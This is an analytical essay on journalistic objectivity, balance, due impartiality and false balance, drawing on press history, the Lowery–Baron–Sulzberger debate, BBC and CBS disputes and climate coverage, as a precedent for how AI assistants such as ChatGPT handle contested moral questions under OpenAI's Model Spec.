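# Journalistic objectivity and false balance as a precedent for how AI assistants answer moral questions

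## What journalists mean by objectivity, balance and impartiality

A person who wonders whether euthanasia should be legal can look for an answer in a newspaper or ask a chatbot. News reporters will set out what the law now allows, what a bill before parliament would change, and what the bill's supporters and opponents say about it. They will not say how members ought to vote; if the paper has a view on that, its editors put it in an editorial. ChatGPT, if it follows the rules OpenAI has published, will give a similar answer that describes laws, social norms and a range of views without giving a verdict. Journalists' record is an obvious place to look for a precedent, because they have spent about a century on rules for such questions. Critics have accused them both of inventing a second side where there was only one and of taking sides when they should not have.

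ChatGPT is an AI assistant, a program that answers people in conversation. It is built on a language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. According to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, the company trained its models further on conversations in which the model plays one participant, called the assistant (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI first issued the Spec in May 2024 and announced its latest reorganisation on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The 2025 edition gives "Should euthanasia be legal?" as an example of the moral questions on which the assistant should by default take no stance. A few others, such as whether slavery should be legal, get a plain answer. The newest edition seems to keep this approach. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites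 its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can take a side when someone asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

OpenAI put its 2025 rule under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", and in its commentary it credits frameworks that stress fairness, balance and reducing editorial bias. Journalists use the same words to mean several different things.

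### The terms

Even people who work on the subject conflate the terms. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, observes that "objectivity" sometimes stands for balance or fairness, and concludes that the concept is not coherent enough to be useful. The University of Vermont's teaching outline *Journalistic objectivity* lists three meanings for the word: a "scientific" attention to fact, neutrality between parties, and the habit of finding two sides to any story. Stray looks for a different concept. It seems better to keep the word and use it only for the attention to fact, since the other two meanings already have names.

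Objectivity, then, means checking claims by a method that other people can inspect, whatever the journalist privately believes. Suppose a reporter opposes a bill to legalise euthanasia, and a campaigner on the same side says that doctors in a country with such a law often end lives without the patient's request. The reporter finds the official records, works out how the officials counted, and prints the figure with its source, even if it is far lower than the campaigner suggested. The reporter still opposes the bill, but a reader who suspects bias can repeat the check.

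Balance is a way of presenting a dispute in which each opposing position gets space. The same reporter could quote one campaigner for the bill and one against, each citing a figure that nobody has checked, and the article would be balanced but not objective. The reverse would be true of an article that consisted only of the check on the records. News Literacy Matters, a teaching site hosted by the City University of New York, denies that balance is a goal of journalism but lists occasions that call for it: a Supreme Court case on the Voting Rights Act, a debate between two candidates for governor, and a breaking story in which facts are missing or in dispute. The court case and the debate are contests between two parties, so leaving one out would misreport the event, and in the breaking story nobody yet knows enough to choose between the competing accounts.

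Neutrality means declining to say which side is right. A newspaper that prints essays for and against the euthanasia bill, then endorses the bill in an editorial, offers balance but is not neutral. A two-line item recording that the bill passed by twenty votes is neutral but doesn't offer balance, because it quotes nobody. Neutrality also differs from objectivity, because a reporter who checks one side's figure and finds it wrong can no longer be neutral about it. The press critic Jay Rosen uses the term "view from nowhere" for a journalist's claim to authority that rests on appearing to have no standpoint.

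Stray proposes to define an AI system's neutrality by how people judge its answers. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. Neutrality in this sense could be measured, but it is closer to balance than to objectivity because it depends on whether people feel fairly represented. Used alone, this definition would penalise an answer for stating a well-supported fact that one side refuses to accept.

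The standard in British broadcasting is due impartiality. *Drivers of perceptions of due impartiality*, from the communications regulator Ofcom, defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Under this definition, a broadcaster need not give every view equal time or represent every argument. What is appropriate may vary with the subject, the type of programme and channel, the audience's likely expectations, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) keep the same definition. The standard also applies to the BBC, whose Charter and Agreement are among the legal bases cited in *Section Five*, the relevant part of Ofcom's broadcasting code.

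Due impartiality differs from neutrality. A presenter covering a satellite launch can say that the earth is round, and so side with astronomers against people who think it flat, without breaching it. A programme about the euthanasia bill would have to give both sides a real hearing, though not equal airtime. Ofcom lists considerations but gives no formula for combining them, so an editor has to judge what each subject is due. The BBC recently gave impartiality more prominence by placing it before accuracy in the editorial guidelines that came into force in September 2025, as Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported. That order is a little odd if "due" depends on the subject, because an editor can hardly tell what a factual dispute is due without first knowing how accurate the competing claims are.

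False balance, or both-sidesism, means presenting positions as comparably supported when the reasons for one are much stronger. Tobacco is the standard example, and climate coverage is the one researchers have studied most. *'Suicide for democracy.' What is 'bothsidesism'* (Muller, 2024) describes how the tobacco industry was able for decades to assert in the news that nobody had conclusively proved the link between smoking and cancer, despite strong medical evidence. An audience that sees a tobacco spokesman and a cancer specialist given equal prominence will reasonably infer that doctors are split. Giving equal prominence to two campaigners who disagree about whether euthanasia is right does not mislead the audience in this way, because the public and the legislature really are divided.

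Muller recommends equal consideration for each side but not necessarily equal treatment, and holds that balance "follows the weight of evidence". Most writers would call this weight-of-evidence reporting, which means describing a dispute and how much support each side has. It works well for tobacco, where studies of smokers settled the question about cancer. Moral questions are harder, because it is much less obvious what would take the place of medical evidence when people disagree about whether a dying patient may ask a doctor to help them die. One of Muller's own examples shows the difficulty. A Sydney newspaper ran a long interview in which the criminal George Freeman praised his own virtues, on the excuse that he was giving his side of the story. Muller objects that the only side that mattered to the public was that Freeman was a criminal. The objection may well be right, but it is a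 judgment about what deserves attention, and no study of the evidence could settle it.

The public and journalists disagree about whether all sides should always get equal coverage. News Literacy Matters cites a Pew Research Center survey in which three-quarters of the American public said journalists should always strive for this, while more than half of the journalists disagreed.

### Where the norm came from

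In *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, Schudson (2001) dates the rise of objectivity as an ideal of the American press to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Benjamin Franklin, defending printers in 1731, had written that both sides ought to have a hearing and that printers would cheerfully serve all writers "that pay them well", but Schudson reads this as a small businessman's caution. Printers avoided local quarrels where they could. In a sample of 1,900 items that Franklin's newspaper printed between 1728 and 1765, only 34 touched on the politics of Philadelphia or Pennsylvania. As the conflict with Britain intensified, staying neutral became harder than taking sides, and newspapers began to promote the views of parties and factions.

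Newspapers stayed partisan for a long time. In the 1890s a typical Republican paper described its own party's rallies as "monster meetings" and often sent no reporter to the Democrats' rallies. When Adolph Ochs took over the *New York Times* in 1896, he promised to give the news "without fear or favor", a phrase that popular histories often quote. Schudson points out that they omit the next paragraph, in which Ochs committed the paper to sound money, low taxes and limited government.

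Muller gives an earlier date, writing that impartial reporting was a well-established norm by the middle of the nineteenth century. The dates may differ partly because Muller writes from Australia and takes the *Manchester Guardian* as a model, while Schudson's evidence is American. Schudson's examples of what newspapers printed strongly support the later date for the United States.

Two popular explanations for the change are that the telegraph rewarded short factual dispatches and that publishers who wanted readers from every party had to drop their partisanship. Schudson finds both incomplete because they explain at most why reporters wrote in a certain way, not why they came to believe that they ought to. Most people like ice cream, he remarks, but nobody thinks it is a moral failing not to like it. If technology or profit had made plain factual writing inevitable, journalists would have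 had no need to preach it.

His answer is that groups put their habits into words as moral rules under particular conditions, and he names four. A group celebrates itself at dinners and award ceremonies, where speakers have to say what it stands for. It comes into contact or conflict with outsiders and wants to distinguish itself from them. It has to train too many newcomers at once for them to learn informally. And its managers want rules that bind their subordinates. American newspapers came to meet these conditions as they grew. The *New York World* employed 1,200 people by 1895, and reporters had their own clubs and craft, above all the interview, which hardly existed before the Civil War. In 1923 the new American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code that called for news reports free of opinion or bias. If Schudson is right, journalists took up the norm partly for professional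 pride and newsroom discipline, so its long success is weak evidence that it leads to truer news, though this doesn't make it a bad norm.

Walter Lippmann argued for objectivity as a way to reach the truth. In 1920, when he was a young editor and essayist, he and his colleague Charles Merz studied three years of *New York Times* reports on the Russian Revolution. They found that the paper had repeatedly reported that the Bolshevik government was about to fall, and they blamed the hopes and fears of reporters and editors more than lying. In *Liberty and the News*, published the same year, Lippmann proposed a remedy based on science. People with different aims could still agree on a method, so journalists needed training in evidence, exact records, and the habit of testing what they were told. He assumed that reporters would have opinions and wanted procedures to catch the errors those opinions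 cause. Muller quotes his description of the resulting reporter, who "will serve no cause" and yet keeps in mind that news exists to help people live successfully. Journalists found it easier to make a routine of serving no cause than of applying the scientific method he proposed.

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman watched newspapermen at work and described how the routine worked in a well-known 1972 article, *La objetividad como ritual estratégico* (the title of its Spanish translation). The article starts from the pressure that deadlines, possible libel suits and reprimands from superiors put on reporters. A reporter under attack for the content of a story can appeal to little except "news judgment", which critics can dismiss as mere opinion. Procedure is a better defense because the reporter can point to it. Suppose a senator announces an hour before the deadline that the country has fallen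 behind in building some missile. The reporter can't check the claim in time, but can establish that the senator said it, put the words in quotation marks, and find an official who denies it. Readers still don't know whether the claim is true, but the reporter can truthfully say that the story includes both sides and that the paper expressed no opinion.

Tuchman calls this a "strategic ritual" that protects newspapermen from the risks of their trade. She has good evidence of what reporters used the procedures for, but not of how often the procedures also produced accurate stories, which they may have done much of the time. Her account still explains how balance could replace objectivity while everyone kept calling it objectivity. Quoting two people is quicker, safer and more visible than the kind of checking Lippmann had in mind.

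### Hallin's three spheres

These rules about fairness to both sides apply only after someone has decided that a question has two sides worth hearing. The most influential account of that decision comes from Hallin (1986), in *The "Uncensored War"*, a study of American reporting on Vietnam. Rosen (2009) describes Hallin's model as a small circle inside a larger one. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, the ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy (Rosen writes "legitimate debate"), and the region outside both circles is the sphere of deviance.

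Journalists behave differently in each of Hallin's three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, they don't need to include an opposing view and can speak openly for values that everyone is presumed to share. A report on the rescue of trapped miners, for example, does not quote anyone opposed to the rescue. Elections and parliamentary bills belong to the sphere of legitimate controversy, where journalists quote the main parties and don't say which is right. Hallin added that practice varies within this sphere. Close to the consensus, objective reporting may amount to passing on official statements, and balance becomes more important as agreement weakens. The sphere of deviance contains people and opinions that journalists and mainstream politicians consider unworthy of a hearing. Journalists expose them, condemn them or leave them out, so someone who wants to bring back slavery gets no right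 of reply in a story about forced labour.

So one reporter can be an advocate in the morning and strictly neutral in the afternoon without feeling that the rules have changed. The model also describes how a newsroom handles a moral question. A newsroom that answers the question outright treats it as settled, placing the accepted answer in the sphere of consensus and its denial in the sphere of deviance. If it reports the positions without choosing one, it treats the question as contested. When a newsroom switches from one treatment to the other, it reclassifies the question.

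Hallin tested the popular belief that the way journalists reported the Vietnam War cost the United States a victory. *The Uncensored War*, a Los Angeles Times review of his book, called this perhaps the most enduring legend about Vietnam. The former correspondent Robert Elegant had written that the outcome was decided "not on the battlefield but on the printed page" and on the television screen. Hallin read everything that the *New York Times* published on Vietnam from 1961 to 1965, analysed hundreds of television reports from 1965 to 1973, some of them from recordings that the Defense Department had made in the early years, and interviewed many of the journalists. He found that reporters stayed close to official perspectives throughout the war rather than steadily opposing the government. Coverage became more critical as officials and members of Congress began to disagree openly with one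 another.

He therefore claims that the borders between the spheres follow disagreement among political elites more than the merits of the arguments. Protesters had opposed the war from early on, but journalists had mostly treated them as a problem of public order. Journalists began to treat opposition as a respectable position once senators held it. If the borders generally move this way, then newsrooms treating a moral question as settled is evidence that political elites agree on it, and only indirectly evidence about the right answer.

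The Vietnam material is thorough for the *Times* in the early years and substantial for television, and it is strong evidence that coverage and official debate moved together. Why they did so is harder to establish. By 1968 the war had lasted longer and killed far more people than it had by 1965, so reporters had new facts to report as well as new dissenters to quote, and the same facts were changing senators' minds. War reporting is also a favourable case for such a general theory because so much of the information comes from the government, whereas a reporter covering euthanasia can talk to doctors, patients, clergy and bereaved families without an official briefing.

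Rosen admires the model but raises a different difficulty, that the internet weakens the authority it describes. Hallin wrote about a handful of newspapers and three television networks. Their audiences were connected to the broadcaster but hardly to each other, so a viewer who thought the networks had drawn a border in the wrong place had little means of finding out how many others agreed. Online, these people find each other quickly and can publish their own view of where the borders belong. A position that is deviant in one outlet is then common sense in another, and it makes less sense to speak of a single sphere of consensus than it did in 1965.

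The objection weakens the idea of a single map more than it weakens Hallin's description of what happens within one newsroom. Every outlet, however small its public, still has opinions it takes for granted and opinions it will not print. An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly with either the objection or Hallin's description, because it is a product of the internet, but hundreds of millions of people ask OpenAI's models questions, and one company writes the defaults.

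## The "view from nowhere" criticism and the defence of objectivity

Rosen took the phrase "view from nowhere" from a philosopher who thought rather well of trying to reach one.

### From Nagel to Rosen

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel asks how someone with one body and one history can also think about the world apart from that position. He argues that people do it by stepping back. A man with a toothache can think of himself as one creature among many, and form a picture of the world that includes both the bad tooth and his own reaction to it. The less the picture depends on who is looking, the more objective it is. Stepping back also matters in ethics. The man wants his pain to stop, but he can see that it would be just as bad if it were someone else's, so anyone has some reason to want it to stop. Nagel doesn't think anyone can complete the process. As the picture becomes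 more detached, it leaves out what the toothache feels like, and the person forming it still has a particular point of view.

Rosen applied the phrase "view from nowhere" to journalism and explained it at length in 2010 on his blog, PressThink. He accepts Nagel's account and compares stepping back to pulling back a film camera, which shows more of the scene but always has a position. He objects to reporters who claim to have no position. *Beyond Objectivity* (Downie and Heyward, 2023) quotes him calling this a form of persuasion, in which the reporter claims to have no starting point, philosophy or ideology and asks to be believed for that reason.

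His argument starts from the fact that every report rests on choices, such as which event to cover, whom to interview, which fact to put first and what to call the people involved. In *Journalism's Essential Value*, A. G. Sulzberger (2023), the publisher of the *New York Times*, writes that the *Times* generally calls a Palestinian who carries out an attack in Israel a "militant", and that it hears protests both from people who would say "terrorist" and from people who would say "freedom fighter". No available word would strike all of them as a plain description. Sulzberger defends the traditional standards, but he accepts the premise that journalists make countless choices of this kind.

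Rosen argues that a reporter who makes these choices while appearing to have no standpoint claims unearned authority. He thinks reporters can earn authority by going where readers can't and finding things out, and that a reporter who forms a view this way loses nothing by expressing it. One reply is that the reporter's standpoint is irrelevant to many claims, since readers can check a figure such as the number of assisted deaths for themselves. This is a good reply about the figure, but it doesn't cover the decision to open the article with the figure instead of with a dying patient, which readers can't check against any record. They would learn something about that decision from knowing what the newsroom considers important.

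The last premise is that readers would trust journalists more if journalists disclosed their own perspectives. This is a prediction about readers, so it needs data to support it.

Critics often conflate the "view from nowhere" criticism with the charge of false balance. In June 2020 the reporter Wesley Lowery wrote on Twitter that "view-from-nowhere, 'objectivity'-obsessed, both-sides journalism" was a failed experiment, which makes three complaints sound like one. Suppose a newspaper prints a police department's account of a shooting as fact without calling anyone else. It has presented the department's view as neutral, but this isn't false balance, because it has given only one side. To fix the story, the newspaper would need to do more reporting and make clear whose account it is. Conversely, a columnist might disclose a long career in the tobacco industry and then present a company spokesman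 and a cancer specialist as equally credible. The columnist has been open about their standpoint but has still misled readers about the evidence, and fixing that would require weighing the studies honestly.

### Lowery's argument about neutral judgments

Lowery, a Black reporter who had covered police violence for the *Washington Post*, made his case more fully in the *New York Times* that month, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. CJR's *Objectivity isn't a magic wand* (2020) reported that he mainly criticised the mainstream press for letting white reporters and their mostly white bosses decide what counted as objective truth. Lowery asked whose assumptions shape a newsroom's coverage when it claims to have none.

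Lowery argues that editors often judge a sentence by whether it will seem objective to a reader they have to imagine. In Lowery (2026), *On journalistic "objectivity"*, he quotes his earlier claim that editors invariably assume this reader is white. If the editors are mostly white too, they are unlikely to notice the assumption. A phrase that suits the imagined reader then passes as neutral, and a Black reporter who objects to it seems to be the one with an agenda.

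Two of Lowery's examples are the phrases "racially charged", for remarks that were plainly racist, and "officer-involved shooting", for cases where the police shot someone. The second phrase comes from police public relations and leaves out who fired. He also points to the white press's record on lynching and the civil-rights movement.

Some of the best evidence for this mechanism comes from the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, which commissioned an audit from Temple University after running the headline "Buildings Matter, Too" over an article about the Floyd protests. According to Downie and Heyward, the auditors found that the paper overrepresented white and male voices, and that its sourcing and editing habits favoured an imagined print reader who was older, whiter, wealthier and more suburban. This closely matches what Lowery described, though the audit covered only one newspaper, which had just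 been through a crisis over race. Saeed Ahmed, a former NPR editor, told Downie and Heyward that one editor assigned him to a pro-Palestinian rally and another removed him because he couldn't be "objective". Ahmed, who is neither Palestinian nor Arab, attributed the removal to his Muslim-sounding name.

This evidence concerns whom reporters quote, which words they use and which reporters editors trust. It does not show that checking a claim against records is a white habit, and Lowery has never claimed that it is.

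His remedy was "moral clarity", and much of the later argument was about what he meant by it. In the passages he quotes from the 2020 article, it requires editors to stop using euphemisms and to say, with evidence, when a politician uses racist stereotypes. Replacing "officer-involved shooting" with "police shooting" requires only accuracy, not a moral theory. "Racist" is harder because the word both describes and condemns. Still, when Donald Trump told a group of Black and immigrant congresswomen to "go back" to other countries, a reporter could compare the remark with an ordinary definition of racism and show readers the comparison. Neither example helps a reporter decide what to say about abortion or euthanasia, where people can agree on the facts and the meanings of words and still disagree.

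The historian David Greenberg objected that journalists working at digital speed usually cannot work out the correct moral position on a policy question. Lowery answers that he never claimed they could. He says he has always endorsed objectivity and never proposed to replace it, and his published essays support him. His tweet about a failed experiment makes the misreading easier to understand, although he complains that his critics took it out of context.

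### The defence by Baron and Sulzberger

Martin Baron, who edited the *Washington Post* while Lowery worked there, defended objectivity in a March 2023 speech at Brandeis University. The speech became the essay *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?*, and he made the same argument in a book that autumn. In *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism*, an excerpt from the book, Baron (2024) writes that everyone wants a judge to weigh evidence without prejudice and a doctor to diagnose without baseless hunches. He argues that journalists should hold themselves to the same standard because they expose judges and doctors who fail to meet it. Like Lippmann, he defines objectivity as a method for correcting reporters' biases, and he adds that it obliges them to state plainly what they find. He rejects the idea that it means neutrality or giving all assertions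 equal weight.

Baron's comparison of journalists to judges works well for checking facts but less well for choosing which facts to report. A trial judge hears the case that the parties bring, has to give reasons, and can be overruled on appeal. An editor chooses which stories to cover and whose views to include, and rarely explains either choice. Lowery's complaint was largely about those choices, so one can accept everything Baron says about judges and still think Lowery is right.

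Sulzberger prefers the word "independence", meaning following facts wherever they lead and putting journalistic process ahead of personal conviction. His best example comes from a refugee camp for the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority from Myanmar. Four young sisters told a *Times* reporter that soldiers had burned their home, killed their mother and abducted their father. After several more days of reporting, she established that little of this was true. The children were competing for the attention of aid groups, and orphans got more of it. The paper published her findings, though it had documented the persecution for years and Myanmar's government could use the article. A publisher naturally picks cases that make his method look good, and one case can't show how often it succeeds. But this one illustrates the method's purpose, because a reporter who wanted only to help the Rohingya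 would have had good reason to stop after the first interview.

Sulzberger also accepts much of the criticism. He calls the old habit of quoting outliers on climate change lazy, agrees that white men have dominated newsrooms, and accepts that news organisations have wrongly suggested that minority journalists couldn't cover their own communities fairly. He regards these as failures to be independent and thinks the ideal still holds. He quotes Lowery with approval on why a newsroom needs people with different experiences.

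He considers some moral questions rightly settled: racism is wrong, women deserve equal rights, and people shouldn't be tortured. He considers related questions open, such as whether colleges should consider race in admissions, when the law should allow abortion, and which methods of coercion are acceptable in a war zone. He wants journalists who are in doubt to treat seriously contested political questions as open. He argues that disagreements fester when the press shuts them down early, and that conventional wisdom is sometimes wrong. As examples of such errors, he cites the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and the overly quick dismissal of the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory.

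Those are good reasons for caution, but his line is less clear than it looks. On facts, he has a test that politicians can't change. Trump lost the 2020 election, however many Republicans believe otherwise. On moral issues, he appeals to what society has "rightly" come to regard as settled, but doesn't say how a newsroom can tell when society is right. If serious political contest is the test, then a party can reopen a moral question by contesting it, which is close to what Hallin found in the coverage of Vietnam. His torture example has a further problem, because after 2001 American officials defended waterboarding by denying that it was torture. Everyone could agree that torture was wrong and still disagree about whether waterboarding was torture.

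Sulzberger applies the rule to medical care for transgender children, which he says society is still working through. Critics of the *Times* replied that airing a broader range of views on it lends legitimacy to an attack on a vulnerable group's rights. He answers that people who demand that a newspaper treat a question as settled are often trying to win a debate by avoiding it. That is surely true of some of them, but people who wanted newspapers to take a clearer stand on segregation made the same demand. A newsroom therefore can't dismiss the demand just by pointing out that some people use it to avoid debate.

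### Lowery's reply and the common ground

Lowery (2023), *A Test of the News*, answered Baron in April 2023, a few weeks before Sulzberger's essay appeared. Lowery accuses retired editors of defending principles that nobody has attacked. He says some of them now call Trump a racist and a liar, though they once kept their reporters from using those words. He thinks newsroom leaders have used "objectivity" more to police what reporters say about themselves than to check what they publish. He traces the practice to 1935, when the Associated Press fired the reporter Morris Watson for work it said was not objective. The Supreme Court and the National Labor Relations Board later found that the agency had really fired him to stop him organising a union.

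He also objects to the way editors invoke Lippmann, who was criticising a press establishment that already called itself impartial. In 1919, a year before he proposed his scientific remedy, Lippmann recommended "race parallelism", in which Black and white Americans would live in separate societies. This does not make his method less sound, but it shows that he could be comfortable with his own bias even though he understood other people's.

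Lowery's alternative to current practice is similar to what Baron defends. Lowery asks for rigour, fairness, context, transparency, attention to nuance, and clear language when the evidence is clear. He would give interested parties a full hearing during the reporting, but would not require the newspaper to print everything they say. Poynter (2023) compared the essays and reasonably asked whether there was really a debate.

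Lowery and Baron also share some moral commitments. Lowery wants journalists to value truth, democracy and the equal treatment of all people, and to say so. Baron wants them to defend democracy, favour equitable treatment, give voice to people who would otherwise go unheard, and oppose intolerance. Sulzberger likewise says that independent journalism has a natural affinity for the rule of law, equal rights and free expression. All three reject neutrality on these matters and think reporters should state well-supported facts plainly.

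They do disagree about reporters' private opinions. Lowery wants editors to judge a journalist's impartiality only by the published work. The *Times* forbids its journalists to support politicians or political causes, because readers may doubt a reporter who marches for a cause and then covers it. If objectivity is a method, Lowery has the better argument in principle, since readers can check the article whatever the reporter's opinions. But most readers never check, and an editor who worries about appearances is responding to how people actually decide whom to believe.

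Sulzberger and Lowery also disagree about which mistake is worse. Sulzberger fears that newsrooms will treat questions as settled too early, and would rather they include too much. Lowery thinks they have often treated questions as open after the evidence was clear, and that this has mostly harmed people who were not represented in the newsroom.

### What Downie and Heyward recommended

Leonard Downie, another former editor of the *Washington Post*, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, published *Beyond Objectivity* through Arizona State University in January 2023. They and their team interviewed more than 75 people, mostly newspaper editors and television executives, along with reporters, academics and press critics. The interviewees included Joseph Kahn of the *Times*, Sally Buzbee of the *Post*, Rosen and Lowery, but no ordinary readers. The interviews are therefore good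 evidence of what people who ran American newsrooms thought, but not of what would make audiences trust them.

Many of the editors had given up the word "objectivity". Emilio Garcia-Ruiz of the *San Francisco Chronicle* said that "objectivity has got to go", and Stephen Engelberg of the investigative newsroom ProPublica said he didn't know what it meant. Buzbee had stopped using the word because it had become a subject of political dispute. Lowery, whom critics had portrayed as objectivity's chief opponent, told the same interviewers that he wholeheartedly endorsed it "as properly defined".

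Downie and Heyward conclude that the traditional concept of objectivity has lost its relevance, but their practical advice keeps most of its method. They say newsrooms should verify facts without compromise, avoid mindless balance, put their resources into original reporting, and show readers how they did the work. They also say newsrooms should hire people from a wider range of backgrounds and listen to them. On reporters' use of social media, they side with the traditionalists, because they believe a reporter who gives opinions on controversial issues weakens the impression of fairness.

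Their advice on standpoint lies between Rosen's position and the older one. They write that every newsroom has premises that shape its choice of stories, and that its staff should discuss these premises candidly. They leave each newsroom to decide whether to publish its premises, but they think support for democratic institutions is worth stating publicly. They are "leery" of journalists who claim moral clarity on controversial issues. The Los Angeles public-radio site LAist went further and published its values, including that systemic racism exists and that the world faces a climate emergency.

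### The disputes at the BBC and CBS News

On 9 November 2025 the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned after the *Telegraph* published a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser on the BBC's editorial standards. His most damaging example was an edition of the documentary series *Panorama* that joined two passages from Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, spoken nearly an hour apart, so that Trump seemed to call directly for violence. The BBC's chairman apologised for an error of judgment. In the terms used here this was a failure of objectivity, because anyone could confirm the distortion by playing the original speech. The edit would have been just as misleading if the producers had announced their opinion of Trump beforehand.

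Complaints about the BBC's reporting on Israel and Gaza are harder to judge. In December 2026 the board appointed Sir Jonathan Stephens, a former senior civil servant, to chair a five-member review of coverage from shortly before the Hamas attack of October 2023 to October 2025. Katz (2026), in *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage*, notes that the BBC had promised the review 21 months earlier and that supporters of each side accuse it of bias. A broadcaster that made serious errors in both directions would also receive complaints from both sides, so editors can't infer from such complaints, as they sometimes do, that their coverage is about right.

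The argument at CBS News has been about who decides what fairness requires. Bari Weiss, an opinion journalist who founded the website The Free Press, became its editor-in-chief in October 2025. That December she held back a *60 Minutes* report on Venezuelan men whom the Trump administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador. Weiss said the report needed more work, including an administration official on the record. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues that the network's lawyers and standards staff had cleared it and that officials had declined to comment. She argued that letting their silence stop a story would give the government a "kill switch". CBS broadcast the report in January 2026. Both women could appeal to recognised rules, Weiss to the rule that reporters should seek a response from the people they accuse, and Alfonsi to the rule that those people can't veto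 a story by refusing to respond.

The dispute grew in June 2026, when Weiss dismissed the programme's top producer and two correspondents and brought in a new chief, Nick Bilton, who had no experience in television news. The network then fired Scott Pelley, one of its best-known correspondents, a day after he had a tense and confrontational exchange with Bilton, according to CBS News (2026). Pelley said the new management had told him to put "falsehoods and bias" into a politically sensitive story and to include unverified assertions (Noveck, 2026, *Whither '60 Minutes'?*, Associated Press). Weiss described the changes as a "new approach". If Pelley is right, the managers abandoned objectivity in the name of correcting bias. He made the accusation publicly just after he was fired, but it concerns particular assertions that someone with the drafts could check.

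In *Scott Pelley Shows How Legacy Media Got It Wrong*, published in *The Intercept*, Balko (2026) blames Weiss for meddling on Trump's behalf but argues that "both sides" journalism had done harm before she arrived. The arguments continued in October over Lesley Stahl's report on Israeli settler violence in the West Bank. In *CBS star weighed quitting as 'heated' Bari Weiss clash upended '60 Minutes'*, Raw Story (2026) relayed an account from the media newsletter Status that the report aired after a "contentious" edit with Weiss.

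### Whether stating a standpoint earns trust

Everyone in these disputes appeals to public trust, which is very low in the United States. In 2023, Sulzberger cited a Reuters Institute survey in which just over a quarter of Americans trusted the news, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Gallup, which asks a different question, found in September 2025 that 28 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, its lowest figure on record. Among Republicans, the figure was 8 per cent.

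Either view could explain these figures. Rosen can say that readers have stopped believing in a reporter without a standpoint, and Sulzberger can say that readers think reporters have given up trying to be impartial. Trust might also have fallen because politicians attacked the press, or because people could find outlets online that agreed with them.

Surveys of what people want from the news give Rosen's prediction less support. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2021, which covered several dozen countries, 74 per cent of respondents preferred news outlets to reflect a range of views and let the audience decide, and 66 per cent thought outlets should try to be neutral on every issue. But people who say they want neutral news may mean news that doesn't contradict them, and the survey could not distinguish between these preferences.

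In a Swedish experiment, Karlsson, Clerwall and Nord (2014) added several kinds of transparency to news items and found almost no effect on how credible readers thought them. The University of Texas's Center for Media Engagement found that a box explaining how and why journalists had reported a story improved readers' opinion of the outlet. Both studies tested openness about how journalists work. *Readers Value Objectivity Over Transparency* (Tandoc and Thomas, 2017) came closer to testing Rosen's claim, and found that readers judged an objectively written article more credible than an opinionated one. Rosen isn't quite recommending opinionated articles, though, since a reporter can disclose a standpoint and still write with restraint. These studies give newsrooms some reason to explain their methods, but little reason to expect that announcing their opinions will win over the general public.

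The effect of publishing a newsroom's values probably depends on who is reading. Kristen Muller, the chief content officer at LAist, told Downie and Heyward that publishing its values had felt like saying what people already widely accepted, and acknowledged that the site operates in a relatively liberal region. A reader in Los Angeles who shares those values may well trust LAist more for stating them. The BBC has to serve both supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians, and any standpoint it announced on the conflict would give one of those groups a new reason to stop listening.

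## False balance on a factual question: climate change

A listener who wants to know whether people are warming the planet needs to hear what the evidence supports, and gains little from hearing the broadcaster's own position. Climate scientists publish their findings and periodically assess them together, so researchers can compare news reports with that record. Climate coverage has therefore become the best-documented case of false balance, and it differs from most of the moral questions to which people later applied its lessons.

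### What the newspapers printed

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They searched databases for the phrase "global warming", set aside editorials, columns and letters, and found 3,543 news articles. They sampled 636 of these by taking roughly every sixth article in date order. Only 340 articles in the sample dealt with whether human activity was causing the warming, and the study's famous figure is based on those.

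The Boykoffs sorted the 340 articles into four categories. Just under 53 per cent were balanced, giving "roughly equal attention" to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. About 6 per cent presented only the case for a human contribution, and about 6 per cent stressed doubts about it. In a typical balanced passage from 1992, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that some scientists believed carbon dioxide was dangerously overheating the planet, and that sceptics saw no evidence of anything beyond natural variation. A reader could not tell from the passage how many scientists held either view.

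The Boykoffs measured the coverage against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. This standard is reasonable, but it changed during the period they studied. In 1990 the IPCC was confident that emissions would warm the planet, but wrote that natural variability might account for much of the warming observed so far. It first reported a "discernible" human influence in its 1995 assessment. A reporter who gave natural causes substantial space in 1991 was therefore closer to the science than the coding suggests. The IPCC's earlier uncertainty doesn't excuse the coverage in 2001 and 2002, when the gap between the newspapers and the scientists was still statistically significant.

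In 1988 and 1989, when George H. W. Bush was promising to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", most of the articles stressed the human contribution. By 1990 his administration was calling for more research before any firm commitment, officials had replaced scientists as reporters' most-cited sources, and balanced articles had become the norm. Although scientists were becoming more certain, reporters began to treat the question as contested when politicians did, as Hallin's account of Vietnam would lead us to expect.

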